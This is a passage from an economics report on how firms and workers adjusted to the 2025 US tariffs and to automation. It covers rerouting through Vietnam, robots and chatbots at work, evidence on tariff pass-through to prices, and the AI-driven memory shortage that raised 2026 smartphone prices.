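| Chinese parts and materials in other exports | 20.4% | $10.8 billion |
| Parts and materials from the rest of the world | 31.0% | $16.4 billion |
| Value added in Vietnam | 39.8% | $21.0 billion |

Chinese goods and parts together account for about 29 percent of Vietnam's growth, and Vietnamese production accounts for less than half.

The estimate depends heavily on using provincial data. With national figures, the same method attributes 21.1 percent of the increase to transshipment. Suppose one province imports $50,000 worth of Chinese lamps for local shops while another makes $50,000 worth of lamps and exports them all to America. National figures would count this as $50,000 of transshipment, while provincial figures would count none. Anyone who infers evasion because Vietnam's imports from China and its exports to America rose together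 is making this mistake.

Transshipment and processing also grew at different times. Zou and Gong (2026), in *Just passing through?*, studied 1,360 exporters in Vietnam that were already selling to the United States in 2017, comparing those whose products faced steep new US tariffs when made in China with those whose products faced smaller ones. Transshipment rose in the third quarter of 2018, as soon as the first tariffs on China began. Processing, in which a firm imports Chinese parts and exports finished goods, did not detectably change that year. It rose sharply only after May 2019, when the tariff on the largest group of Chinese products went from 10 to 25 percent. By the third quarter of 2019, processing had raised the more exposed firms' exports of finished goods by 98 percent. The growth came from consumer goods, and processing of capital goods such as machinery did not significantly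 increase.

Zou and Gong's sample probably understates transshipment because it excludes firms founded after 2017, and Iyoha and colleagues found that newly established firms accounted for nearly all of the increase in transshipment. Zou and Gong found that exporters bought more from suppliers inside Vietnam, but a substantial part of that increase also came from China, because the local suppliers had imported parts from there.

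### What it costs to switch

The lamp importer pays $125 for a Chinese lamp under the 25 percent tariff and could buy a Vietnamese one for $110. Switching would save $15 a lamp, or $15,000 a month on 1,000 lamps. If new moulds, safety tests and trial shipments cost $90,000, the importer recovers the money in six months. Under a 10 percent tariff, the Chinese lamp would also cost $110, so the importer would keep its Chinese supplier.

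Zou and Gong explain the 2019 surge in a similar way. They argue that a 10 percent tariff was too small to justify the fixed cost of moving, and that the rise to 25 percent also convinced firms the tariffs would last. Some of the delay may be the time it takes to set up a production line.

Switching suppliers to avoid a tariff can save the importer money while making the country worse off. When an importer pays $125 for a Chinese lamp, $100 goes abroad and $25 goes to the US Treasury as a tariff. When it pays $110 for a Vietnamese lamp instead, all $110 goes abroad. The importer saves $15, but the Treasury loses $25, so the country pays $10 more for the same lamp. Economists call this trade diversion.

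Rerouting also causes forecasters who rely on actual tariff rates to leave out part of a tariff's cost. An importer that has switched to Vietnam pays no duty, so its actual tariff rate is zero, but each lamp costs $10 more than before.

A new supplier may also lose its advantage. The 2025 tariffs covered Vietnam as well as China. In the year to September 2025, the actual tariff rate rose 28 percentage points on Chinese goods and about 11 points on goods from Southeast Asia. At those rates, the Chinese lamp costs $128 and the Vietnamese one about $122. The saving falls from $15 to about $6, so recovering the $90,000 takes nearly 16 months.

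### New tasks at the same firm

A worker who moves to other tasks at the same firm keeps their colleagues and seniority. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied how often this happened when German factories installed industrial robots. They used social security records to follow 720,562 manufacturing workers from 1994 to 2014. At the start, the workers were 22 to 44 years old and had been in their jobs for at least two years.

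The economists compared workers in industries that added many robots with similar workers in industries that added few. A boom could lead an industry both to buy robots and to keep its staff, so the economists based their estimates on the robots the same industries installed in other rich countries. The table compares a worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot growth (26 more robots per thousand workers) with one at the 25th (5.5 more).

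| Where the person worked, 1995–2014 | Difference in days worked | Difference in earnings, as a share of one year's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Original employer | +171 | +43% |
| Other manufacturers | –91 | –37% |
| Outside manufacturing | –50 | –15% |
| All employers | +30 | –9% |

With more robots, workers stayed longer at their original employer, and they spent about 60 percent of the extra days in a different occupation. The new occupations tended to pay better and involve less routine work. The estimated loss in total earnings over two decades was 9 percent of one year's pay, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

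Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who had to leave their plants lost out. Earnings at other manufacturers fell by 37 percent of a year's pay, partly because more people stayed put and so worked fewer days elsewhere. But the drop of 91 days would account for only about a quarter of a year's pay. The rest suggests that those who moved were paid less, although neither figure is precise. Machine operators, whose work robots do most directly, lost about 41 percent of a year's pay in total.

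German institutions explain part of the result. The tendency to stay was twice as strong in regions with above-average union membership, where dismissing people is harder. Employers there may have moved workers to new tasks for that reason. American employers face fewer limits on dismissal.

### A new employer

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) found that automation in the Netherlands made workers more likely to leave their employers. The study used data on automation spending from 2000 to 2016 by firms in all private industries except finance. Because firms tend to buy automation in bursts, the economists could use the timing to compare people already working at an automating firm with similar workers whose firms were not automating at that point.

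Over the next five years, workers at automating firms lost a total of 9 percent of one year's earnings, or nearly five weeks' pay. Almost all the loss came from days without work. An earlier version of the study, *Automatic Reaction* by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, reported little change in wage rates and found that unemployment and other benefits offset only part of the loss. Older workers, those with a mid-level education and those at smaller firms lost the most.

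The 9 percent is an average over everyone who worked at the firm when it automated, including those who stayed. If, hypothetically, one worker in ten bore the whole loss, each would have lost 90 percent of a year's pay. Automation still displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually.

Headcount would not have revealed these losses, because a firm can grow while some of its existing workers lose their jobs. Acemoglu et al. (2025) found that Dutch firms that adopted robots employed about 4 percent more people than similar firms that did not.

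Bessen and colleagues found no comparable losses when firms invested in computers, so it matters whether firms use AI more like a computer or more like automation. The evidence is mixed. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, people used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help them do a task themselves about half the time. Businesses that built Claude into their own software handed the task over entirely in 77 percent of uses.

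### A new occupation

In the first half of the twentieth century, telephone companies in the United States installed mechanical switches, one city at a time, to replace their operators, the young women who connected calls by hand. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that had made the change with cities that had not. They also followed individual operators from one census to the next, using family trees to trace women who had changed their surnames on marriage.

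The change eliminated most operator jobs and may have closed off entry-level work for as many as 10 to 15 percent of the young women in the largest age groups. Young women's employment still held up in later years because offices and restaurants were hiring. Women aged 19 to 22 found jobs that paid about as well, while those aged 16 to 18 more often ended up in lower-paid ones.

The women who were already operators fared worse. Ten years later they were less likely to be operators than similar women in other cities, and less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were more often in lower-paying occupations.

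Telephone operators could move into typing and waiting tables because those jobs were growing and mechanical switches couldn't do them. Language models, however, can do much of the work in related office jobs too. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note in *AI and jobs* that an occupation with little exposure to AI may still be at risk if many of its workers come from highly exposed ones, because displaced people will compete for the same jobs. If AI took over much of bookkeeping, payroll clerks might face more competition for jobs as well as AI that can do part of their work.

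### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on how workers change tasks and employers in response to AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accounting, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

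By December 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect on chatbot users' earnings or hours larger than 2 percent. An earlier version of the paper (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) put the limit at 1 percent and found that chatbots saved users an average of 3 percent of their time.

Tasks changed much more than pay. Eighty-five percent of chatbot users said they spent some of the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure. About 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, compared with about 8 percent where employers did nothing to promote them.

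Some of the new tasks in Denmark are better described as costs of AI than as replacements for the work it takes away, which is how forecasters usually count new tasks. About 35 percent of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output and making sure its use followed the rules. Many teachers reported looking for homework that students had written with AI, and one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot still had extra work because of chatbots.

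Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other Danish workers. This is weak evidence that AI helps people move up. Workers who change occupation by choice often do so for better pay, and newcomers to a job may use chatbots because they are new. The survey also sampled people who held one of the 11 jobs in June 2024, so it missed anyone who had already left for worse work. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for such losses by following everyone employed at these workplaces before ChatGPT's release. People whose employers encouraged chatbot use did not leave their occupations more often or work fewer hours than the rest.

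These results are compatible with Raymond and Dillon's finding that GitHub Copilot reduced technical hiring. The reduction they found was only about 0.16 percent of an average firm's technical staff each month. A cut of that size would have been too small for Humlum and Vestergaard to detect, because they could rule out only changes in monthly hiring and departures above 0.5 percent of employment.

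Their records also end in December 2024. The AI agents that firms use in 2026 can do work that would take a skilled person a day or more, which the chatbots of 2024 could not.

### Measuring the mix of occupations

If AI pushed many people out of exposed jobs, the mix of occupations would change faster than usual. Researchers at Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale looked for this in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, up to about August 2025. The mix changed slightly faster than it did in the early years of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely changed, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise.

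A simple measure of this kind adds up the size of the change in each occupation's share of employment and halves the total. If 100 workers include 40 clerks and 60 cooks one year, and 35 clerks and 65 cooks the next, the mix has changed by 5 percent. Such a measure would quickly detect large numbers of office workers moving into restaurants. But it records no change if a bookkeeper switches from entering invoices to advising clients, or moves to another accounting firm at lower pay. It also stays at zero if every occupation shrinks by a tenth, which is why the researchers looked at the unemployed separately.

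Small groups barely affect the national job mix either. Telephone operators made up less than 1 percent of American workers, so losing most of their jobs would have moved the mix by less than a percentage point. If 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs are 2 percent of all workers, the 19 percent shortfall in their employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found would change the mix by less than 0.4 points. The Brookings researchers acknowledge that their method would miss a small disruption but detect a very large one.

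### Who pays when the totals hold steady

Total employment held up in German regions with many robots, as did employment among young women in American cities with mechanical telephone exchanges, but different groups lost out. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the fall in factory jobs, and workers already in the factories mostly kept their places. Young people who entered the labour market after 1994 accounted for just over half of the net fall in manufacturing jobs. More of them went to university and fewer took apprenticeships, so some may have ended up better off. These regional estimates are imprecise, and by the stricter of Dauth and colleagues' two margins of error, the fall in factory jobs could be due to chance. In the American cities, newcomers found other work, while existing operators suffered lasting losses.

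One likely reason is speed. German factories added robots over two decades, slowly enough to retrain some workers and wait for others to retire. When a city switched to mechanical telephone exchanges, most of its operators were no longer needed, and too few would have quit in time to avoid layoffs. Job protection probably mattered too, since German workers were more likely to stay with their employers where unions were stronger. The two cases come from different countries and periods, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

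American workers have little protection against layoffs, yet young applicants have borne most of the measurable change in AI-exposed jobs so far. That fits the explanation based on speed, because most firms have adopted AI gradually. If firms began to hand whole jobs to AI within months, attrition would be too slow to reduce staff in time, and more of the burden would fall on experienced workers, as it did on the telephone operators.

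## Who bears a cost increase: profit margins and prices under the tariffs

An importer that keeps its old supplier has to pay the duty, and someone along the supply chain then earns less or pays more. Most studies of the 2025 tariffs measure pass-through either at the border or in shops. Pass-through at one is a poor guide to pass-through at the other, because an exporter can leave its price unchanged and the importer can then absorb the whole duty without raising its own prices.

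### When an exporter cuts its price

Gopinath and Neiman give a formula for the share of a tariff that shows up in the price the importer pays, duty included:

pass-through = 1 / (1 + Γ + Φ)

Γ (gamma) measures how much the exporter cuts its markup, the gap between its price and its cost, when its price rises relative to competitors' prices. Φ (phi) measures how much the cost of making one more unit falls when a higher price reduces sales. If both are zero, pass-through is 100 percent and the exporter does not change its price.

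Suppose the lamp factory pays overtime to fill its orders. If a tariff reduces its sales, the overtime stops and the last lamp costs less to make. The factory then earns more by charging a little less and winning back some of the lost orders. Gopinath and Neiman calculate Φ by multiplying two numbers, the percentage change in that cost when output changes by 1 percent and the percentage change in sales when the price changes by 1 percent. If these are 0.1 and 2.5, Φ is 0.25 and pass-through is 1/1.25, or 80 percent, so the importer pays about 8 percent more under a 10 percent tariff.

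Γ depends on how customers react as the price rises. If each 1 percent increase always reduces the factory's sales by the same percentage, its most profitable markup never changes, and Γ is zero. If buyers switch more readily the further the lamp's price rises above those of rival lamps, the factory earns more by accepting a smaller markup. A Γ of 0.25 alone also lowers pass-through to 80 percent. With both at 0.25, it is 67 percent.

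The formula describes one small exporter whose rivals don't change their prices. In 2025 nearly every foreign supplier faced new tariffs at once, so rivals' prices rose too, and each exporter had less reason to cut its own.

### Prices at the border

Gopinath and Neiman measured border pass-through in two ways, first using official import price indexes, which track goods of fixed quality. In the year to September 2025, the price of Chinese goods before duty fell by 2.5 percent, while the tariff importers actually paid on them rose by 28 percentage points. The cost to importers therefore rose by about 25.5 percent, or 91 percent of the tariff increase. Adjusted for earlier price trends, pass-through was 94 percent for China, 82 percent for the European Union, 71 percent for Britain and above 100 percent for Japan.

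They also compared price changes across about 87,000 product-country combinations in customs records and again found pass-through of 94 percent. The same method gave 80 percent for the two years ending in December 2019.

Other economists reached similar results for 2025. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) estimated 90 percent in *Tariffs in 2025*. Germany's Kiel Institute found 96 percent in records of more than 25 million shipments, according to SGI Europe. Azzimonti and Titcomb estimated 98 percent overall and at least about 95 percent in every month, but only 83 percent for food.

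Some exporters did cut prices. Gopinath and Neiman cite International Monetary Fund research showing that Japanese carmakers lowered their American prices relative to what they charged elsewhere. Others may have absorbed costs through the exchange rate. The dollar fell in 2025, so a European factory that kept charging $100 for a lamp received fewer euros for it. Gopinath and Neiman estimate that when a currency gains 10 percent against the dollar, the dollar price of goods from that country rises by about 0.8 percent. The exporter absorbs much of the loss, apart from what it saves on materials priced in dollars, even though customs records show no price cut.

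### The case that exporters paid more

The economist Caroline Freund disagrees with the consensus. Her study of 50 countries, *Tariff Incidence and Market Power*, found that foreign exporters absorbed 40 to 50 percent of the tariff increases. Dominant exporters absorbed 50 to 65 percent, and smaller suppliers little or nothing.

Freund weights each combination of product and country by the value of its trade before the tariffs, while most studies count every combination equally. Suppose one country ships $100 million of lamps and cuts its price enough to absorb half the duty, while nine others ship $1 million each and absorb none. Exporters absorb 5 percent of the duty on average if each country counts equally, but 46 percent if countries are weighted by trade. In *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*, a column reposted by WITA, Freund argues that tens of thousands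 of tiny exporters dominate the unweighted results.

Weighting alone does not seem to explain the disagreement. Gopinath and Neiman also ran a trade-weighted version and found 88 percent pass-through, with a margin of error from about 62 to 114 percent, while Freund's preferred estimate is 53 percent. The two estimates also differ in the months they cover and in how they account for each country's usual price changes. Market power does not clearly explain pass-through in Gopinath and Neiman's data either. Nearly 80 percent of imported toys and games came from China, yet importers paid the full tariff on them.

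*Tariff Pass-Through and Import Reallocation* (Ahn, Rotunno and Ruta, 2026) finds that average prices before duty can also fall because importers switch to cheaper sources, some of them lower in quality. Importers still paid the whole tariff on any given product from a given country. If an importer buys half its lamps at $100 and half at $80, then switches entirely to the $80 lamp, its average price drops from $90 to $80 although no factory has cut its price. *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated* (Durante and York) notes that Freund's adjustments do not completely rule out this effect. It adds that many "foreign exporters" are affiliates of American companies, so part of whatever exporters absorbed came out of American profits.

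Exporters can also absorb a cost without a visible price cut. *Did Foreigners Pay America's Tariffs?* (Ganapati and Hottman 2026) explains this with bulk discounts. Suppose a factory charges $100 a lamp for orders of 1,000 and $106 for orders of 500. A tariff makes the importer halve its order, and the factory keeps charging $100 to hold on to the customer. The price looks unchanged, but the factory has given up $6 a lamp. After allowing for this effect, Ganapati and Hottman put pass-through in 2018–19 at 60 percent.

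Most estimates still find that exporters bear about a tenth of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. Many of these estimates apply similar methods to the same customs records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest suppliers could plausibly bear well over a tenth.

### What a pass-through of 26 percent means

Amiti and colleagues estimate that 26 percent of a tariff on all imports passes through to consumer goods prices over twelve months. The figure could be that low even if businesses had absorbed none of the tariff, so it doesn't show that they absorbed the other 74 percent.

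Suppose the government puts a 10 percent tariff on all imports, and businesses pass on the full amount. An imported kettle that sells for $100 costs $50 at the border, and the rest of the price covers transport, wages, rent and profit. The tariff adds $5, which raises the kettle's price by 5 percent. If a third of consumers' spending on goods goes to imports like this one, the average price of goods rises by a third of that, or about 1.7 percent. Dividing 1.7 by the 10 percent tariff gives a pass-through of 17 percent, even though businesses passed on the whole tariff.

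Transport, wholesale and retail margins make up 53 percent of what Americans pay for consumer goods, according to Amiti and colleagues, and the goods themselves make up the other 47 percent. If sellers in the US absorb none of the increase, a 1 percent rise in the cost of the goods should raise shelf prices by 0.47 percent. Amiti and colleagues estimate 0.56 percent, which suggests that sellers passed on the whole increase. The margin of error runs from about 0.30 to 0.82 percent. At the low end, sellers would have passed on 64 cents of each extra dollar.

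Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez (2025), in *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs*, report a similar-looking figure, 24 percent, but it measures the rise in imported goods' prices as a share of the tariff on those goods, without averaging in domestic goods. They followed the daily prices of about 359,000 products at five large American retailers and identified where each product was made, partly with AI searches. On the same basis, Amiti and colleagues' result would be about 50 percent, since it implies that a 10 percent tariff raised the prices of imported goods by about 5 percent.

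How much of the tariff firms absorbed at 24 percent pass-through depends on how much of the shelf price is border cost. Cavallo and colleagues assume that border cost is half the shelf price and that importers paid the full tariff. They conclude that consumers bore up to 43 percent of the burden and American firms the rest. Economists at the Federal Reserve calculate that tariffed products sell on average for 2.7 times their price at the border. On that estimate, passing on the full dollar cost would raise the shelf price by only 37 percent of the tariff rate, and 24 percent is about two-thirds of that. Firms would then have absorbed about a third of the cost, compared with more than half under Cavallo and colleagues' assumptions.

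### Dollars and percentages

A firm absorbs a cost in dollars when its profit per unit falls. It absorbs a cost in percentage terms when profit falls as a share of the price, which can happen even if the dollar profit stays the same. The lamp importer's costs, including rent, wages and delivery, rise from $130 to $155 a lamp under the 25 percent tariff:

| Shop price | Profit per lamp | Profit as a share of the price |
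|---|---|---|
| $150, before the tariff | $20 | 13.3% |
| $165 | $10 | 6.1% |
| $175 | $20 | 11.4% |
| $178.85 | $23.85 | 13.3% |

At a price of $175, the importer has passed on the full $25 duty and kept its dollar margin, but its percentage margin has shrunk. To keep the same percentage margin, it would have to raise the price by $28.85.

In 2025, American sellers seem to have come closer to passing on cost increases dollar for dollar than to keeping their percentage margins. If shops had kept their percentage margins, a 1 percent rise in the cost of goods would have raised shelf prices by 1 percent, which is outside Amiti and colleagues' margin of error. A company that passes on every dollar of a cost increase still has a lower percentage margin, which an investor can mistake for a squeeze.

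### Why American-made goods also became more expensive

Amiti and colleagues separated price rises on American-made goods from those on imports by first estimating how tariffs changed import prices and American factories' prices, and then how both fed into 67 categories of consumer prices. For a 10 percent tariff on all imports, they estimate the following rises in consumer goods prices, in percentage points:

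| Months after the tariff | Dearer imports | American producers' dearer inputs | Weaker foreign competition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 1.76 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 2.16 |
| 9 | 1.65 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 2.34 |
| 12 | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 2.64 |

The effect of imports on shelf prices was nearly complete after six months. The two effects on American-made goods roughly doubled over the next six months and became clearly detectable only after nine to twelve months. A factory that buys foreign steel has to use it, sell the product and renegotiate prices with its customers before the cost reaches a shop. The total at twelve months is uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 1.45 to 4.38 points.

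Imported materials make up about 18 percent of the variable costs of American consumer-goods makers. If these companies passed on a 10 percent duty on those materials in full, their prices should rise by 1.8 percent. Amiti and colleagues estimate a rise of 2.6 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that producers raised their profit margins.

Cavallo and colleagues found that prices responded faster to weaker competition. Between March and early September 2025, prices of imported goods at the five retailers rose 5.4 percent above their earlier trend and prices of domestic goods rose 3 percent above theirs, with pass-through at 20 percent. By October, the increases were 6.2 and 3.6 percent, and pass-through was 24 percent. Domestic prices rose most in categories where tariffed imports made up more than half of the products, and there they moved almost in step with import prices.

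Both results may be right. Amiti and colleagues measure the competition effect in factories' prices. If a shop raises the price of an American lamp because the Chinese one beside it has gone up, the factory's price does not change. The shop then earns a larger margin on the American lamp, which can help pay for a smaller margin on the Chinese one. A study of imported goods alone would count the smaller margin as absorption and miss the larger one.

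### How long sellers absorbed the cost

During the 2018–19 tariffs, American firms at first absorbed most of the cost, according to Pricing Lab's *Tariff Tracker*, a Harvard Business School project. Cavallo and colleagues report that pass-through to shelf prices was below 5 percent a year after those tariffs began, far less than in 2025.

Other evidence suggests this overstates what shops absorbed. Bai, Jaccard and Stumpner (2025) found that a 10 percent tariff in the US–China trade war raised the price of a given barcode by about 1.4 percent, but the price per unit of weight by 2.9 percent. The rest of the increase came mostly from stores replacing old products with new ones. Cavallo and colleagues follow identical products in their 2025 data, so they miss increases of this kind, and their estimate of 24 percent may be too low.

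In *The Slow Climb*, Hacıoğlu-Hoke, Malladi and Feler (2026) matched the purchases of up to 200,000 households with the countries where about 27,000 products were made. The prices of Chinese goods did not change significantly until roughly August 2025. By December they were almost 8.5 percent higher than a year earlier, while prices of American products had risen by less than 2 percent on average. Tariffs on China had risen by 26 to 30 percentage points, and the researchers estimate that at least 28 to 32 percent of that increase reached retail prices.

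They give two reasons for the delay besides the stockpiles. Customers were more sensitive to price than after the pandemic, and retailers unsure whether the tariffs would last were wary of raising prices because increases are hard to reverse. These reasons suggest postponed price increases more than a permanent cut in profit. By December, pass-through had reached about 30 percent, roughly four-fifths of the 37 percent that would count as full pass-through if goods sell for 2.7 times their border price.

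Federal Reserve economists Minton, Ray and Somale (2026) found in *Detecting Tariff Effects on Consumer Prices in Real Time* that sellers were no longer absorbing any of the tariff cost by early 2026. They calculated how much prices in each of 59 categories of goods would rise if sellers passed on every dollar of duty, from almost nothing for books to about 8 percent for some appliances. They then compared these predictions with actual monthly prices from January 2024 to February 2026. Three months after a tariff increase, prices had risen by about half the eventual amount, and after seven months sellers had passed on the full dollar cost.

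On this estimate, the tariffs had raised the prices of core goods (goods other than food and energy) by 3.1 percent by February 2026. Core goods are about a quarter of core spending, so this raised core prices as a whole by 0.8 percent. The confidence bands are wide, and Minton and colleagues describe the conclusion that pass-through settles at around 100 percent as tentative.

Like Amiti and colleagues, they adjust for anything that affected all goods in the same month. Without that adjustment, the estimated effect on core prices fell by about half, to 0.4 percent. Tariffs may have made households poorer and so held down prices of all goods. In that case, some sellers accepted lower profits on goods that weren't subject to tariffs. Falling oil prices or the end of pandemic shortages could also explain the difference.

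American sellers seem to have absorbed part of the tariffs' dollar cost, but mostly only temporarily. They took on about half of it in the first three months and little or none by the seventh, so the profit cushion that Frankel saw at the end of 2025 was probably nearly gone by February. Percentage margins may have stayed lower, because passing on only the dollar cost leaves profit a smaller share of each sale.

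Exporters, by contrast, may have absorbed more of the cost over time. The New York Fed estimated American importers' share of the burden at 94 percent for the first eight months of 2025 and 86 percent by November, according to ITIF (2026), a think tank. Gopinath and Neiman also suspect that their 94 percent estimate is higher than their 80 percent estimate for 2018–19 because it covers a shorter period. A supplier may need time to see how many orders it has lost before it agrees to a discount. But the New York Fed's economists found no price cuts by exporters in 2018–19, as they note in *Who is paying for the 2025 U.S. tariffs*, so the pattern is not well established.

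In April 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale predicted about three times the price rise that followed. If shops had passed on the full dollar cost by February, their margins cannot explain much of that gap. The smaller tariff that importers actually paid is a better explanation. Margins matter more for the timing of price rises, because a forecaster who expected full pass-through within three months would have predicted about twice the rise that occurred.

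The Supreme Court's ruling against the emergency tariffs then changed who bore the cost. Suppose a factory cut its price from $100 to $96 and the importer paid $24 in duty. Once the government refunds the $24, the importer has paid $4 less than it did before the tariff, at the factory's expense. Durante and York describe this part of the tariffs as a transfer from foreign exporters to American importers. An importer that absorbed the duty recovers its lost profit, and one that passed the duty on to customers receives the refund on top of what they paid. Pass-through estimates for 2025 are therefore a good guide to what shoppers paid that year, but a poor guide to which companies ended up worse off.

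### Sales and jobs

Tariffs also reduce how much exporters sell. Azzimonti and Titcomb estimate that each 1 percent that tariffs added to the cost of a good reduced the quantity imported by about 1.4 percent. At that rate, a 10 percent tariff would cut the number of lamps a factory sells to the United States by about 13 percent. The factory would lose about 13 percent of its profit from American sales even if its price and profit per lamp stayed the same.

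An American county with many furniture factories may gain jobs when tariffs make imported furniture more expensive, while one whose factories use imported steel may lose jobs because higher costs squeeze profits or reduce sales. Azzimonti and Titcomb measured how exposed 3,108 counties were to each effect, using each county's mix of industries in 2024 and the duties importers actually paid. They then compared changes in unemployment and labour force participation across counties.

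Counties with more protection from imports had slightly lower unemployment. Where input costs rose more, unemployment did not change detectably, but slightly fewer people were in the labour force. Azzimonti and Titcomb suggest that workers who lose jobs when most local employers face the same higher costs may stop looking for work. In counties with more than 500,000 jobs, the tariffs lowered the unemployment rate, which averaged 4.3 percent, by about 0.03 percentage points. The rate fell by a tenth or more in only four counties, each with fewer than 1,000 employees.

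After the 2018–19 tariffs, by contrast, employment fell in the more exposed manufacturing industries. Earlier research that Azzimonti and Titcomb build on found that higher input costs and foreign retaliation outweighed the gains from protection. They caution against reading much into the contrast, since the 2025 tariffs covered far more goods and drew a different response from trading partners. The outcomes being compared also differ, since a county can lose factory jobs without a rise in unemployment if other employers are hiring.

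Comparing counties misses any effect they all shared. If tariffs made employers everywhere more cautious, for example, the comparison would miss that part of the half-point rise in national unemployment in 2025. Azzimonti and Titcomb also leave out foreign retaliation against American exports. Their evidence weighs against large job losses concentrated in the places most exposed to tariffs, but it cannot show how much of the national rise the tariffs caused.

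## A price rise that forecasters underestimated: memory chips and phones

Forecasters in April 2025 mostly overestimated the tariffs' effect on prices that year, but forecasts for 2026 underestimated the rise in phone prices. In December 2025, the market research firm IDC thought a shortage of memory chips might raise the average price of a phone by 3 to 5 percent in 2026, or 6 to 8 percent at worst. A year later, it expected about 29 percent. AI caused the shortage, because data centres buy memory from the same few manufacturers as phone makers.

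### Why data centres and phones compete for chips

A phone needs two kinds of memory. DRAM holds what the phone is working on, and NAND stores photos and apps. The processors that run AI models need a more expensive form of DRAM, high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking chips so that data moves faster.

According to IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), the three biggest memory makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, moved factory space and investment to data-centre memory because it earns them more. A silicon wafer used in a memory stack for an AI processor cannot also be used to make memory for a mid-range phone. IDC still expected supply to grow in 2026, by 16 percent for DRAM and 17 percent for NAND, but this was slower than usual and demand was growing faster.

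Multiyear supply agreements and committed AI orders took up about half of the available capacity by December 2026, according to *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan, 2026), which summarizes IDC's latest forecast. IDC does not expect much relief before the second half of 2028.

### A year of revisions

*Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025* (Popal, Reith and Scarsella, 2025) gives IDC's official forecast for 2026. IDC added two worse scenarios about two weeks later. The February figures below come from *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026), the May figures from *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (IDC, 2026), and the August figures from *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (IDC, 2026). Gangwar (2026) reported the December revision for the news site Android Authority in *New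 report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

| Date of forecast | Average price in 2026 | Change in price | Change in shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2025 | $465 | about +2% | –0.9% |
| December 18, 2025, moderate scenario | – | +3% to +5% | –2.9% |
| December 18, 2025, pessimistic scenario | – | +6% to +8% | –5.2% |
| February 2026 | $523 | +14% | –12.9% |
| May 2026 | $550 | about +21% | –13.9% |
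| August 2026 | $581 | +27.6% | –16.7% |
| December 2026 | $586 | +28.7% | –14.0% |

The two approximate percentages compare IDC's dollar figures with a 2025 average of about $455, which its later forecasts imply. The last row is partly a forecast because it includes a projected average of $736 for the final quarter of 2026.

Like IDC, the research firm Omdia underestimated the drop at first. It expected shipments to fall by 7 percent in 2026 and later changed that to 12.2 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Smartphone prices to hit record high as volumes fall 12% in 2026*. *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (Wang, 2026) reported that in July, phone makers thought the drop might stay in single digits. Shipments in the quarter that began that month were 22 percent lower than a year earlier.

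Much of the forecasting error came from the size of the rise in memory prices, for which IDC's December 2025 scenarios gave no figure. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that by October 2026 memory cost phone makers about 350 percent more than a year earlier, after quarterly increases of 50 to 100 percent. In May 2026, IDC also cited the war between the United States and Iran, which had raised oil prices and transport costs.

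Some of the remaining error came from how firms responded. In August, IDC wrote that more brands were passing the cost on to customers and that prices were rising faster than it had expected. IDC never published the share of the cost it expected makers to absorb, so it is impossible to divide the error exactly between a bigger shock and makers absorbing less than expected.

### Why makers of cheap phones could not absorb the cost

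Memory made up 20 percent of the cost of a cheap phone's parts in the third quarter of 2025 and now makes up 54 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures that Baburajan cites. If the other parts cost the same as before, the price of memory must have risen by about 370 percent, close to IDC's figure of 350 percent.

In a hypothetical example, memory rises to 4.7 times its old price. It accounts for 20 percent of the cost of a cheap phone's parts and 12 percent of an expensive phone's. IDC put memory's share at 10 to 15 percent for flagship phones before most of the increase.

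| | Cheap phone | Expensive phone |
|---|---|---|
| Shop price in 2025 | $150 | $1,100 |
| Cost of parts | $80 | $500 |
| Of which memory | $16 | $60 |
| Maker's profit | $5 | $300 |
| Extra cost of memory | $59 | $222 |
| Profit if the price stays the same | –$54 | $78 |
| Price rise that would cover the extra cost | 39% | 20% |

The maker of the expensive phone could keep its price the same and still make a profit, though a much smaller one. The maker of the cheap phone has $5 to put towards a $59 increase. It could charge $209, but IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) notes that few people in poorer countries buy phones above $200, and that established brands compete harder at those prices. Earlier that winter, IDC had warned that brands with thin margins, such as Transsion, Xiaomi and Honor, would have to pass on at least part of the cost.

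### What phone makers did

Phone makers first delayed the impact by shipping more phones than usual at the end of 2025, before the higher memory prices took full effect. This helped only briefly, and in February IDC already expected shipments in the first quarter of 2026 to be 6.8 percent lower than a year earlier.

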